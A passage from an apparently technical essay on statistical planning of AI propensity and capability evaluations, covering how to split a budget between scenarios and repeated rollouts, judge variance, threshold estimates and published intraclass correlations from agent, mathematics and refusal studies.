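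Hemming, Eldridge and colleagues (2017), in *How to design efficient cluster randomised trials*, reject both 1/ICC and a rival rule of 2/ICC. They argue that the benefit of adding participants declines gradually, with no definite cutoff, and recommend plotting the whole curve. Their example is a trial of a rapid test for a bacterial infection during labour, with hospitals as the groups and an ICC of 0.03. The 1/ICC rule would set the limit at 33 women per hospital. Power, the chance of detecting an effect of a chosen size, levelled off at around 100 women per hospital, and precision at around 400. By the formula above, 33 women reach 51% of the ceiling, 100 reach 76% and 400 reach 93%.

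When a plan is close to the ceiling, adding a few hospitals can greatly reduce the number of women the trial needs. If women could be assigned individually, the trial would need 228 in each arm for 90% power. The women in one hospital can never provide more information than 1/0.03, or 33.3, individually assigned women, so six hospitals per arm could not reach 228 at any size. Seven could reach at most 233, and each would have to enrol 1,383 women to reach 228. Nine hospitals would need only 103 each, so adding two hospitals per arm would reduce the whole trial from 19,362 women to 1,854.

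A researcher who underestimates ρ may discover too late that the ceiling is too low for the study. Guittet, Giraudeau and Ravaud (2005), in *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, consider a trial with 15 clusters per arm and a modest expected effect. To reach 80% power, it needs 25 patients per cluster if the ICC is 0.02 and 98 if it is 0.05. If the ICC is 0.10, no cluster size is enough, although adding clusters has no such limit. An evaluator with a fixed stock of scenarios runs the same risk if her pilot underestimates ρ.

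### Why the best number can be far beyond 1/ICC

In the running example, v is 2.3 and 1/ρ is 3.3, yet the optimal rollout count m* is about 15. The rule of thumb differs from the optimum because it describes only how much a further rollout adds, while the optimum also accounts for how much of the budget that rollout uses compared with a new scenario.

The optimum m* = √(Rv) is the geometric mean of the cost ratio R and the variance ratio v, so it exceeds v, the halfway point, whenever a scenario costs more than v rollouts. It exceeds 1/ρ when R is greater than 1/(ρ(1−ρ)), which is 4.8 for ρ = 0.3 and 21 for ρ = 0.05. At the optimum, the share of the ceiling is √R/(√R + √v), or 87% in the running example.

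The variance of the estimate is σ² divided by the total number of effective observations, so the best plan is the one that buys the most of them per dollar:

| Rollouts per scenario | Cost of scenario with its rollouts | Effective number | Effective observations per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $202 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 3 | $206 | 1.88 | 9.1 |
| 15 | $230 | 2.88 | 12.5 |
| 100 | $400 | 3.26 | 8.1 |

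Another rollout of every scenario is worth buying as long as it adds more independent observations per dollar than the plan's average so far. The 15th rollout adds 0.027 of an independent observation for $2, or 13.7 per $1,000. This is more than the average of 12.5 after 14 rollouts, so the 15th is worth buying. The 16th adds 12.2 per $1,000, slightly less than the average, so the money is better spent on new scenarios, apart from any small sum left over from rounding.

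If the evaluator had treated 1/ρ as a cap and stopped at three rollouts per scenario, her budget would have covered 48 scenarios, and her standard error would have been 4.2 points instead of 3.6. The cap can also be too high. If ρ is 0.05 and a scenario costs four times as much as a rollout, 1/ρ is 20 but the optimum, m*, is about 9.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* measures the variances on a set of coding problems and reports that 1 + σ_w²/σ_b², which equals 1/ρ, ranges from 1.05 to 1.71 across models. The paper calls this quantity the "variance ceiling". Even unlimited repetition would narrow a model's confidence interval by only 2–23%. At the pooled variance ratio, one run per problem reaches 78% of the ceiling and five runs reach 95%. Under the rule of thumb, one would therefore stop after the first run, but five runs are optimal at the cost ratio of 88 mentioned earlier.

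But extra rollouts may add little even when the optimum is far beyond 1/ICC. If problems cost ten times more still, the optimum on this benchmark would rise to about 16 runs, yet an evaluator who stayed at five would have an interval only 1.3% wider than the best achievable, because five runs already provide most of the precision that repeated rollouts can add. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe likewise say that diminishing returns set no hard cutoff, even for the fairly high correlations they measured on two mathematics benchmarks.

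### A claim about one scenario and a claim about the population

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe state the ceiling as a theorem, which they call information saturation. If ρ is above zero, the average over rollouts of one scenario converges to that scenario's true rate as the number of rollouts grows. Its variance as an estimate of the population rate falls toward σ_b² but never below it, and its effective sample size approaches 1/ρ.

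They add that this is a property of the sample mean and "not a universal information bound for every estimator". An evaluator who knows more about the population can sometimes do better. Suppose she knows that half of all scenarios never trigger the behaviour and the other half trigger it at the same unknown rate r. The population rate is then r/2. If she draws a scenario of the second kind, she can estimate r, and hence r/2, as precisely as she likes by running enough rollouts. The plain average would converge to r, twice the right answer. But few evaluators know the pattern of rates in advance, and if the assumed pattern is wrong, more rollouts will not correct the error.

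The theorem matters for their main question of what a sequential test on repeated rollouts can certify. They distinguish a *realized* claim, about the scenario actually drawn, from a *population* claim, about the average over all scenarios. The two differ widely in the earlier ten-scenario population, where the overall rate is 10% but eight scenarios never trigger the behaviour. An evaluator who draws one scenario and runs it 1,000 times has an 80% chance of seeing no occurrence. If she sees none and treats the rollouts as independent observations from the population, a conventional 95% interval will put the rate below 0.4%. That bound holds for the scenario she drew, but the population rate is at least 25 times higher. Here ρ is 4/9, so her 1,000 rollouts give no more information about the population rate than 2.25 independent ones would.

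Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe study tests that decide whether a model gives a particular answer more than half the time. Such a test works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and stakes a fraction of it on each rollout, winning the stake if the answer appears and losing it otherwise. If the answer's true rate is one half or less, the bets are at best fair, and a 1939 theorem by Ville implies that the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check the results after every rollout and stop once the capital reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is above one half.

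This guarantee holds for the realized claim, whatever ρ is, but not for the population claim, because all the bets concern one scenario. If that scenario favours the answer, the bets are favourable and the capital tends to grow, even when the answer is not favoured on average. With suitably chosen stakes and an unlimited number of rollouts, the chance of certifying a false population claim is at least the share of scenarios that favour the answer. More rollouts bring the error rate closer to that share, which is unrelated to the nominal 5%.

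They checked this in a simulation with ρ set to 0.09. The population claim was false, but 37% of the simulated scenarios favoured the answer. The effective number of rollouts levelled off near the predicted limit of 1/ρ, or about 11. A test with a nominal error of 5% certified the false population claim 32% of the time, but was wrong about the realized claim only 0.5% of the time.

The repaired test averages the rollouts within each scenario and places one bet per scenario on that average. Because the scenarios are independent draws from the population, Ville's limit now applies to the population claim. In the hardest case, where the answer's average rate was exactly one half, the repaired test certified wrongly 3.3% of the time. Its capital can grow only when the evaluator adds a scenario, no matter how many rollouts she has of the earlier ones.

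## Theory: goals that change the answer

Fifteen rollouts per scenario suits the running example because the evaluator wants to estimate one model's average rate over a population of scenarios and writes each scenario from scratch. With a different goal, she still weighs the error from sampling scenarios and the error from sampling rollouts against how much of the budget each scenario and rollout uses. But different variances enter the calculation, so m* changes, sometimes by a lot.

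### A fixed set of scenarios

Suppose a test set contains N scenarios and the evaluator wants the average rate over exactly those N. If she picks n of them at random and runs each m times, the variance of her estimate is

Var = (1 − n/N) σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm)

Here σ_b² is the variance of the N true rates, computed with N − 1 in the denominator. The factor (1 − n/N) is the finite population correction from survey sampling, which accounts for the fraction of scenarios already sampled. When n = N, the first term is zero and the only remaining uncertainty comes from randomness in the rollouts.

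The table takes a finished benchmark of 100 scenarios with the variances of the running example, 0.048 and 0.112.

| Plan | Rollouts in all | Standard error, fixed-set target (points) | Standard error, population target (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 scenarios, 10 rollouts each | 500 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 100 scenarios, 5 rollouts each | 500 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 100 scenarios, 20 rollouts each | 2,000 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
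| 100 scenarios, 100 rollouts each | 10,000 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Since the scenarios already exist, she should run all of them before repeating any. After that, quadrupling the rollouts halves the error for the fixed-set target, but the error for the population target can't fall below 2.2 points.

The scenarios in a fixed set may still cost money. Say a company has 60 recorded incidents, and each takes $200 of work to turn into a runnable scenario. The first term of the formula equals σ_b²/n − σ_b²/N, and the subtracted part doesn't depend on n or m, so it doesn't change the best split. With $10,000 the evaluator should still build 43 scenarios and run each 15 times. Her standard error is then 2.2 points for the average over the 60 incidents, compared with 3.6 for the population average. With $20,000 the formula gives about 87 scenarios, but only 60 incidents exist, so she builds all 60 and spends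 the rest on 66 rollouts of each. The standard error is then 0.5 points for the fixed set and 2.9 for the population.

A claim about deployment needs the population target, because users will bring situations that are not in the test set. The fixed-set target suits narrower claims, for example that a new version of a model no longer fails on a list of known incidents. Quoting the 0.5 points as the uncertainty about deployment understates that uncertainty by a factor of almost six.

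The mix of tasks in deployment can also differ from the mix in the benchmark. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent completes one kind of task 20% of the time and another kind 80% of the time. Three quarters of the tasks it meets in use are of the first kind, so its success rate there is 35%. A benchmark with one task of each kind has a fixed-set average of 50%, and unlimited rollouts on those two tasks would still give 50%.

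### Two models on the same scenarios

Evaluations are often used to test whether one model shows a behaviour more than another, or whether a round of training reduced it. If both models run on the same scenarios, a scenario that elicits the behaviour from both raises both rates and largely cancels out of the difference. The best allocation then depends on how much the difference between the models varies from scenario to scenario.

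Miller writes that variance as ω². With m_A rollouts per scenario for model A and m_B for model B, the estimated difference has variance

Var = (ω² + σ_A²/m_A + σ_B²/m_B) / n

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the two within-scenario variances. If the two models' true rates have the same variance σ_b² and a correlation r across scenarios, then ω² = 2(1−r)σ_b². At r = 1 the difference is the same in every scenario and ω² is zero.

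Miller's formula has no prices in it, but they are easy to add. With equal within-scenario variances and m rollouts for each model, a scenario costs c_s + 2m c_r, because the evaluator pays for every added rollout twice. Minimising the variance for a given budget gives

m* = √(R(1−ρ)/ρ) × 1/√(2(1−r))

At r = 0.5 the two changes cancel and the optimum stays at 15. At r = 0.8 the factor is 1.58 and the optimum is about 24 rollouts per scenario on each model. At r = 0.95 it is 48. If the models' rates are unrelated, the optimum falls to 11, since the evaluator gains nothing from the pairing and still uses twice the budget for each rollout.

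With $10,000 and r = 0.8, she can afford 33 scenarios with 24 rollouts on each model, and the difference has a standard error of 2.9 points. Keeping m at the old optimum of 15 would allow 38 scenarios and raise the standard error only to 3.0 points. Sharing scenarios matters much more. If she spent $5,000 on each model and wrote separate scenarios for each, the standard error would be 7.3 points, and she would need about six times the budget to match the shared design. She must also analyse the results as pairs. If she used shared scenarios but combined the two standard errors as though the tests were independent, she would report 5.7 points and might miss a real difference.

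The smallest difference a test can detect depends on the same variance. By Miller's formula, a test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 standard errors, which is about 8 points here. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and a correlation of 0.5, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

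In the formula, r is the correlation between true rates. The evaluator observes only averages over a few rollouts, and chance variation in those averages weakens the observed correlation. In the running example, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.24 with one rollout per scenario and about 0.69 with 15. An evaluator who uses the uncorrected correlation from a single-rollout pilot will choose an m that is too small.

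The two models can also get different numbers of rollouts. The best number for model A is (σ_A/ω)√(c_s/c_A), where c_A is the price of one of its rollouts, and likewise for B. If the new model costs four times as much to run as the old one and the variances are similar, the old one should get twice as many rollouts.

Even two versions of one model can respond differently to the same test. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on 104 banking-support tasks. The average pass rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but the observed rate fell on 28 tasks. Chance explains some of those falls, though probably not all. An evaluator who assumes r is close to 1 because the models are related may therefore put too much of her budget into rollouts.

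### Scenario families and judge calls

Evaluators rarely write hundreds of scenarios from nothing. They take a seed, say a chatbot that discovers its operator's fraud, and vary the names, the industry or the wording. The resulting *scenario family* adds a level above the scenario, and the judge model that scores each rollout adds a level below. Write F for the number of families, g for scenarios per family, m for rollouts per scenario and j for judge calls per rollout. If each level is a random draw within the one above, the variance is

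Var = σ_f²/F + σ_v²/(Fg) + σ_r²/(Fgm) + σ_j²/(Fgmj)

The four variances are between families (σ_f²), between variants within a family (σ_v²), between rollouts of a variant (σ_r²) and between repeated judge calls on one rollout (σ_j²). In the earlier notation, σ_b² = σ_f² + σ_v², and with a single judge call per rollout, σ_w² = σ_r² + σ_j². Only adding families reduces all four terms.

Suppose that in the running example 0.036 of the between-scenario variance of 0.048 lies between families and 0.012 within them. Two rollouts of the same scenario still have a correlation of 0.3. Two rollouts of different variants in one family have a correlation of 0.036/0.16, or 0.225, and rollouts from different families are uncorrelated. A new variant is therefore closer to a repeated rollout than to a scenario from a new family. However many variants the evaluator generates from one seed, the family is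 worth at most 1/0.225, or 4.4, independent observations, compared with 3.3 for a single scenario.

The square-root rule carries over to each pair of neighbouring levels:

g* = √((σ_v²/σ_f²)(c_f/c_v))

m* = √((σ_w²/σ_v²)(c_v/c_r))

Suppose a new seed costs $180 and each variant $20, so the first scenario of a family costs $200 as before. Then g* is 1.7 and m* is 9.7.

| Plan for $10,000 | Families | Scenarios | Rollouts | Standard error (points) |
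|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 variant per seed, 15 rollouts each | 43 | 43 | 645 | 3.6 |
| 2 variants per seed, 10 rollouts each | 38 | 76 | 760 | 3.5 |
| 10 variants per seed, 10 rollouts each | 17 | 170 | 1,700 | 4.7 |

The third plan has four times as many scenarios as the first but a larger error. If the evaluator forgot about the families and treated the 170 scenarios as unrelated, she would report a standard error of about 1.9 points instead of 4.7.

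Capability benchmarks contain families too, and Miller computed their effect on standard errors with real models. The mathematics benchmark MGSM has 250 questions, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, and grouping the translations of each question raised it to 1.62. That increase implies a correlation of about 0.28 between two translations of a question, using the design-effect formula with translations in place of rollouts. Grouping questions by passage tripled the standard error for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

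The top level adds error only if the claim extends beyond the settings tested. Milletarì and Kundu tested their base model on about 100 tasks in each of five business settings, and its pass rate ranged from 45.7% in consulting to 64.0% in retail. Based on their figures, the average over the five settings has a standard error of about 1.5 points for a claim about those five alone. For a claim about business settings in general, the standard error is about 3.3 points, estimated from the spread between the five and assuming they are a fair sample.

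Judges complicate the formula, since the same judge usually scores every scenario. Repeated calls average out its inconsistency but not its leniency. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, treat a panel of K_tot judges as a fixed set and define the target as the panel's average score. When K of those judges score every rollout, the variance gains a further term,

(σ_γ²/K) × (K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1)

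where σ_γ² is the variance of the judges' offsets from the panel average. The term contains neither n nor m, and it vanishes when the whole panel is in use. If one judge in the running example stood 5 points away from the panel, the total error would be about 6.2 points rather than 3.6, and no number of scenarios or rollouts would remove the difference.

Using every judge on every rollout takes many judge calls. Zhu and colleagues instead assign the judges in rotation, one per rollout, so that each scores an equal share and their average offsets cancel. They prove that, for a fixed number of judge calls, this has the lowest variance of the three schemes they consider. Rotation works even with one rollout per scenario, because the cycle can continue across scenarios. It doesn't correct a bias that all the judges share.

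Their budget counts only judge calls, which favours spreading the calls over as many rollouts as possible. Long agent runs cost far more than judging them, so a second call on the same rollout may be worth buying. If $1.90 of the $2 in the running example pays for the run and $0.10 for the judge, and judge noise accounts for 0.022 of the 0.112 within-scenario variance, the square-root rule gives two calls per rollout. Using two calls lowers the standard error only slightly, from 3.59 to 3.57 points.

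### Generalizability theory

Educational testers have long had to combine such levels. A pupil's mark depends on the questions, the examiner and the day, and *generalizability theory* splits the variance in marks among these sources. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same analysis, citing a 1972 work by Cronbach and colleagues.

The theory divides the work into two studies. In the generalizability study, the tester collects pilot data with several conditions at every level and estimates each variance. In the *decision study*, she uses those estimates in the variance formula to compute the error for designs she hasn't run, such as twice the questions with half the examiners. The table of family plans above is a small decision study with prices added.

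Under the theory, the planner must also declare each level either random (a sample from something larger) or fixed. This is the distinction between the population target and the fixed-set target, applied to each level separately. A bank testing its own support chatbot might treat the setting and the judge panel as fixed and the scenarios as random. The theory also separates errors that affect an absolute score from errors that affect a ranking. A judge who is equally harsh on two models distorts both rates but not the difference between them, so a comparison may need fewer judges than an absolute claim.

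A decision study requires a pilot with at least two conditions at every level. With one scenario per family, for example, an evaluator can't separate σ_f² from σ_v², just as she can't estimate ρ from single rollouts.

### The share of scenarios above a threshold

An average rate doesn't show whether the behaviour is concentrated in a few scenarios. An evaluator who worries about that may prefer to report the share of scenarios whose true rate exceeds a threshold, such as one half. She would estimate this share by counting the scenarios in which more than half of the rollouts showed the behaviour.

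That count is biased because chance in the rollouts makes the observed rates more spread out than the true ones. Suppose the true rates follow a beta distribution (a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1) with the running example's mean of 0.2 and variance of 0.048. The true rate then exceeds one half in 12.1% of scenarios.

| Rollouts per scenario, m | Scenarios with the behaviour in more than half of rollouts | Scenarios with the behaviour at least once |
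|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20% |
| 5 | 15.0% | 48% |
| 15 | 13.2% | 66% |
| 101 | 12.3% | 86% |

The middle column is too high because more scenarios lie just below the threshold than just above it, so random variation moves more of them above it than below it. Adding scenarios doesn't correct this. With one rollout each, a million scenarios would give a precise estimate of 20.0%, which would still be too high.

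Banks face this problem when they estimate the chance that a portfolio's loss will exceed a limit. They first simulate many possible states of the market at a future date. They then need the portfolio's value in each state, which for complicated contracts takes a second, inner simulation. Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, asked how to divide a computing budget between the two. Market states correspond to scenarios, inner simulation runs to rollouts, and the loss limit to the threshold.

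They show that the bias is approximately θ/m. The constant θ depends on how steeply the distribution falls at the threshold and how noisy a single inner run is there. For large loss limits it is usually positive, so the simulation overstates the risk. The mean squared error, which adds the variance to the square of the bias, is then roughly

α(1−α)/n + θ²/m²

where α is the true share above the threshold. Their proof assumes smooth distributions, while yes/no scores produce rates in steps of 1/m, so the formula is only a guide for evaluators. In the beta example θ is about 0.18, which predicts a bias of 1.2 points at m = 15. The actual bias is 1.1.

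Minimising this error under the budget gives

m* = (2θ²C / (α(1−α)c_r))^(1/3)

The formula now includes the budget C but not the resources needed for a new scenario. Adding one rollout per scenario loses the same amount of precision whatever those resources are, but it reduces the bias. For large budgets, the number of rollouts per scenario should grow as C^(1/3) and the number of scenarios as C^(2/3), and the mean squared error falls as C^(−2/3). Halving the typical error therefore takes eight times the budget, compared with four times when estimating a mean. *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (2022) attributes the same rates to the 2010 journal version of the article.

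For the running example, the formula gives 14.7 rollouts per scenario, close to the optimum for the mean. But with eight times the budget, the optimum for the threshold share doubles to 29, while the optimum for the mean stays at 15. If scenarios are free, as with logged conversations, one rollout of each is best for the mean, but the optimum for the threshold share is still about 15. Spending $10,000 on single rollouts of 5,000 free scenarios would overstate the share by 7.9 points, while spending it on 15 rollouts each of 333 scenarios would reduce the typical error to about 2 points.

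Gordy and Juneja also offer two ways to reduce the number of inner runs needed. The first, a jackknife, compares the estimate from all inner runs with estimates from some of them to cancel most of the bias. In the beta example, the estimate is 15.0% at five rollouts and 13.2% at fifteen. If the bias is proportional to 1/m, these extrapolate to 12.3% for an unlimited number of rollouts, close to the true 12.1%. The correction adds some variance. The second method chooses the number of inner runs as the results come in. A scenario with no occurrences in ten rollouts is very unlikely to have a true rate above one half, so the evaluator can stop there and use the remaining rollouts on scenarios near the threshold.

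Identifying which scenarios fall above or below a threshold takes many more rollouts than estimating their share. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) examined how reliably researchers can identify the mathematics problems that a small language model solves at most 10% of the time. They measured agreement between two evaluations of the same model as the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on either. The predicted agreement was 0.63 with 8 rollouts per problem and 0.73 with 16. About 40 rollouts were enough for 0.80, while 0.90 would take a projected 242. Chakma and colleagues fixed two of their predictions before collecting the data, and both results fell within the stated intervals. The numbers depend on how many problems lie near the threshold, so they don't transfer directly to propensity tests. A small increase in m can also lower agreement,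 because a 10% limit allows no successes in 8 rollouts but one in 10.

The same chance variation inflates any estimate of how much scenarios differ. In the running example, the averages over five rollouts have a variance of 0.070 across scenarios, compared with 0.048 for the true rates. Feng and colleagues ran into this problem when they measured how strongly a judge model's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions. As a check, they gave a judge identical inputs under different labels, so the true dependence was zero. With two calls per label, the usual estimate was 0.041 and a corrected one was −0.005. The corrected estimate measures agreement between calls and excludes each call's agreement with itself. On another set of judgments, the correction reversed the order of two judges.

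Measuring how much scenarios differ requires at least two rollouts per scenario, and more are useful if the evaluator wants to know whether scenarios differ at all. Feng and colleagues show that, with n scenarios and m rollouts per scenario, the smallest detectable spread between scenarios is proportional to 1/(m√n). Doubling the rollouts per scenario therefore lowers it as much as quadrupling the number of scenarios. This advantage disappears once the differences are obvious and the evaluator wants to know how large they are across the population of scenarios.

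### Whether the behaviour ever appears

Some evaluators count a scenario as a failure if the behaviour appears in any of its m rollouts. A scenario with true rate p then fails with probability 1 − (1−p)^m. At a 5% rate, it fails 5% of the time with one rollout, 54% with 15 and over 99% with 100. Across the whole evaluation, the share of failed scenarios rises from 20% to 86% for the same model, as the last column of the table above shows. The choice of m therefore affects what the evaluator measures as well as how precisely, and the share of failed scenarios isn't comparable between evaluations with different m.

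The remedy is to choose a number k for its meaning, for instance the number of times a user might plausibly retry a request, and to estimate 1 − (1−p)^k from m ≥ k rollouts. Milletarì and Kundu give the standard unbiased estimator for a scenario with x occurrences,

1 − C(m−x, k)/C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k rollouts out of m. It is the share of all possible groups of k rollouts that contain at least one occurrence. With one occurrence in 15 rollouts and k = 5, it gives 1/3. Putting the observed rate of 1/15 into the formula for p gives 0.29, which is too low on average.

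With k fixed, the square-root rule applies again to the average over scenarios. In the beta example with k = 5, if the evaluator divides her rollouts into separate groups of five and scores each group once, the between-scenario variance is 0.130, the within-scenario variance is 0.120, and a group costs $10. The optimum is four groups per scenario, or 20 rollouts. An estimator that averages over all possible groups of five makes better use of the same rollouts.

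The choice of k can change the result of a comparison. In Milletarì and Kundu's study, the retrained model was clearly ahead on single attempts, but the versions' chances of at least one success did not differ significantly over five attempts and were almost the same over 20. For a propensity, the analogous finding would be that training made a behaviour rarer without removing it from any scenario.

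A count of zero is weak evidence that a behaviour never occurs. Chakma and colleagues looked at 218 mathematics problems that a rule used by earlier researchers had excluded because the model earned no reward on them during training. The model solved 116 of them at least once in 128 later attempts at each.

For very rare behaviours, the best m depends on whether the behaviour is spread evenly across scenarios or concentrated in a few. Suppose the overall rate is 1 in 2,000 and the evaluator uses the usual plan of 43 scenarios with 15 rollouts each. If every scenario has that rate, the 645 rollouts have a 28% chance of showing the behaviour at least once, and only their total number matters. If instead one scenario in 1,000 triggers it half the time and the rest never do, the plan has a 4% chance of including such a scenario, and more rollouts of the same 43 can't raise that chance. An evaluator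 who sees no occurrences can't tell which case applies. The usual 95% upper limit after zero occurrences in T independent trials is about 3/T. For the share of scenarios that reliably trigger the behaviour, T is 43 rather than 645, so the limit is about 7%. An evaluator looking for rare triggers should therefore run many scenarios a few times each, or search deliberately for provocative ones and give up the claim that her scenarios represent the population.

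## Measurements: how alike are rollouts of the same scenario

The running example assumes an intraclass correlation ρ of 0.3 between two rollouts of the same scenario. Measured values range from below 0.1 to about 0.8. Most come from capability tests, where scenarios differ because some questions are harder than others, and these values may not apply to deception or sabotage. A few refusal and sycophancy studies report enough detail to calculate ρ for a propensity.

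### Estimating ρ from repeated scores

An evaluator who has run n scenarios m times each can estimate ρ by a one-way analysis of variance. She computes the variance of the scores within each scenario, dividing by m − 1, and averages the results over all scenarios. This average estimates the within-scenario variance σ_w². She then computes the variance of the n scenario averages, dividing by n − 1. Chance in the rollouts inflates that figure to σ_b² + σ_w²/m on average, so she subtracts the excess:

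estimate of σ_b² = variance of scenario averages − (estimate of σ_w²)/m

Suppose she runs five scenarios four times each and sees the behaviour 0, 0, 1, 2 and 4 times. The scenario averages have a variance of 0.175, and the average variance within scenarios is 0.117. Subtracting 0.117/4 from 0.175 gives a σ_b² of 0.146, so ρ is 0.146/(0.146 + 0.117), or 0.56. Without the subtraction, ρ would be 0.60. With m rollouts per scenario, skipping the subtraction adds 1/m to the ratio σ_b²/σ_w², so the error in that ratio is largest when m is small.

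### Sixty-four trials per question

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) has the most repetitions. It ran most models 64 times on each question, had another model judge the answers, and counted timeouts as wrong. The questions came from two benchmarks, GAIA, which requires reasoning and tools such as web search, and FRAMES, which requires facts from several documents. On GAIA, the paper tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, at three levels of difficulty with 53, 86 and 26 questions. The correlations ranged from 0.30 (GPT-4o at Level 3) to 0.77 (GPT-5 at Level 1). On a random sample of 50 FRAMES questions, the correlations for eight model set-ups ranged from 0.50 to 0.74.

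They also recomputed the GAIA correlations from fewer trials. The values fell as trials were added, and from this they concluded that an ICC settles after 8 to 16 trials at Levels 1 and 2 and after about 32 at Level 3. But their printed formula uses the variance of the question averages as σ_b² without subtracting the sampling noise in those averages. For GPT-4o at Level 3, that omission alone would make the estimate fall from about 0.48 with two trials to 0.33 with 16, and they reported 0.43 and 0.32.

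Because the omission adds a known amount, 1/m, to the variance ratio, one can remove it from the published figures:

| Trials per question | Level 2, as reported | Level 2, corrected | Level 3, as reported | Level 3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
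| 64 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The table is for GPT-4o. In five of the six combinations of model and level, the corrected value varies by at most 0.02 as the number of trials per question rises from two to 64. The exception is GPT-4o at Level 3, where only 6.6% of attempts were correct. Two trials of 26 questions would contain about three correct answers, too few for a stable estimate. The convergence therefore looks like a bias that shrinks as m grows, and the corrected formula gives a usable estimate from two trials per question if there are enough questions. At 64 trials the bias is negligible, so the paper's headline values remain valid.

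An agent can have a low ICC even when it behaves consistently, if its results differ little between questions. Mustahsan and colleagues read a low ICC as a sign of inconsistency, and so conclude that GPT-5, with an ICC of 0.63 at Level 3, is more consistent than GPT-4o, with 0.30. But in their data, the within-question variance was about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so two attempts at the same question disagreed about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5. GPT-4o had the lower ICC because it failed nearly every question nearly every time, which left little difference between questions. The same can happen with a rare propensity. If the true rate is close to zero in almost every scenario, ρ can be low even though the model almost always does the same thing.

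### Mathematics, professional tasks and judged conversations

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe ran Claude Haiku 4.5 30 times on each of 300 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 150 competition problems (AIME). They used 10 runs to find the model's most common answer to each problem and scored the other 20 by whether they matched it. The scores measure consistency, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores perfectly. They found ρ = 0.44 on GSM8K and 0.48 on AIME.

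When the AIME problems were sorted into five groups by how often the first ten runs agreed, ρ within each group was only 0.04 to 0.14. The model and the problems were the same, but the problems within each group were more alike. So ρ depends on the range of scenarios in the test as well as on the model. An evaluator who writes scenarios of similar difficulty or temptation should expect a lower ρ, and a larger optimal rollout count m*, than one who covers a wide range.

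Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 long professional tasks that award partial credit. The between-task variance was 0.143 and the within-task variance was 0.040, so ρ was 0.78. If the between-task figure still includes run-to-run noise in the five-run means, subtracting that noise lowers ρ to 0.77. Most tasks' scores hardly varied across repeats. The median standard deviation was 0.007, compared with 0.350 for the tasks whose results moved between fail, partial and pass. The coding problems in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* also had a pooled ρ of about 0.78, and individual models ranged from 0.58 to 0.95.

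Zhu and colleagues separately measured the variance from scenarios, repeated generations and judges for five models on two conversation benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, which each model answered ten times. MindEval has 50 simulated therapy sessions of ten turns, which each model ran five times. Computed from their published variances, ρ is 0.32–0.50 on MT-Bench and 0.07–0.14 on MindEval. This assumes that the judges rotate so that their average offsets cancel, and it counts the unexplained remainder as within-scenario variance. All MindEval scenarios use the same scoring criteria with different patient profiles, so they differ little in difficulty.

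On MT-Bench, the estimated generation variance was zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so nearly all the apparent variation between rollouts of a scenario came from the scoring. If all five judges scored every rollout, most of that noise would average out and ρ would rise to roughly 0.66–0.77 on MT-Bench and 0.19–0.30 on MindEval. Having a single judge score everything would also raise ρ, but misleadingly. If that judge were harsh on a particular scenario, every rollout of it would score lower, which would look like a real difference between scenarios.

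*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* attributes about 54% of its score variance to repeated runs. The corresponding correlation of about 0.46 can't be compared with the values above because the runs are grouped by agent configuration.

### Refusals and sycophancy

Researchers who repeat safety prompts often report only how many verdicts changed. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) says that most repeated-prompting studies "remain descriptive". But the share of changed verdicts and the overall rate often suffice to calculate or bound ρ.

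Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each of 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Larsen reports the share of requests whose label changed across the five runs and the average share of a request's runs that received its most common label. Apart from rare three-way splits, requests whose label changed split 4–1 or 3–2, so the two published figures determine how many requests fell into each group.

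For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, the label changed on 23.6% of requests and average agreement was 92.6%, which implies 4–1 splits on 10.2% of requests and 3–2 splits on 13.4%. The variance within a request is 0.2 for a 4–1 split and 0.3 for a 3–2 split, so σ_w² for "refused or not" is at most 0.061. It may be lower, because some labels changed only between partial and full compliance. The model refused 79.3% of the time, which gives a total variance of 0.164 and a ρ of at least 0.63. The same calculation gives lower bounds of 0.82 for Gemma 3 12B, 0.63 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.34 for Qwen 3 8B. The bounds are approximate because the refusal rates are averages over all four temperatures.

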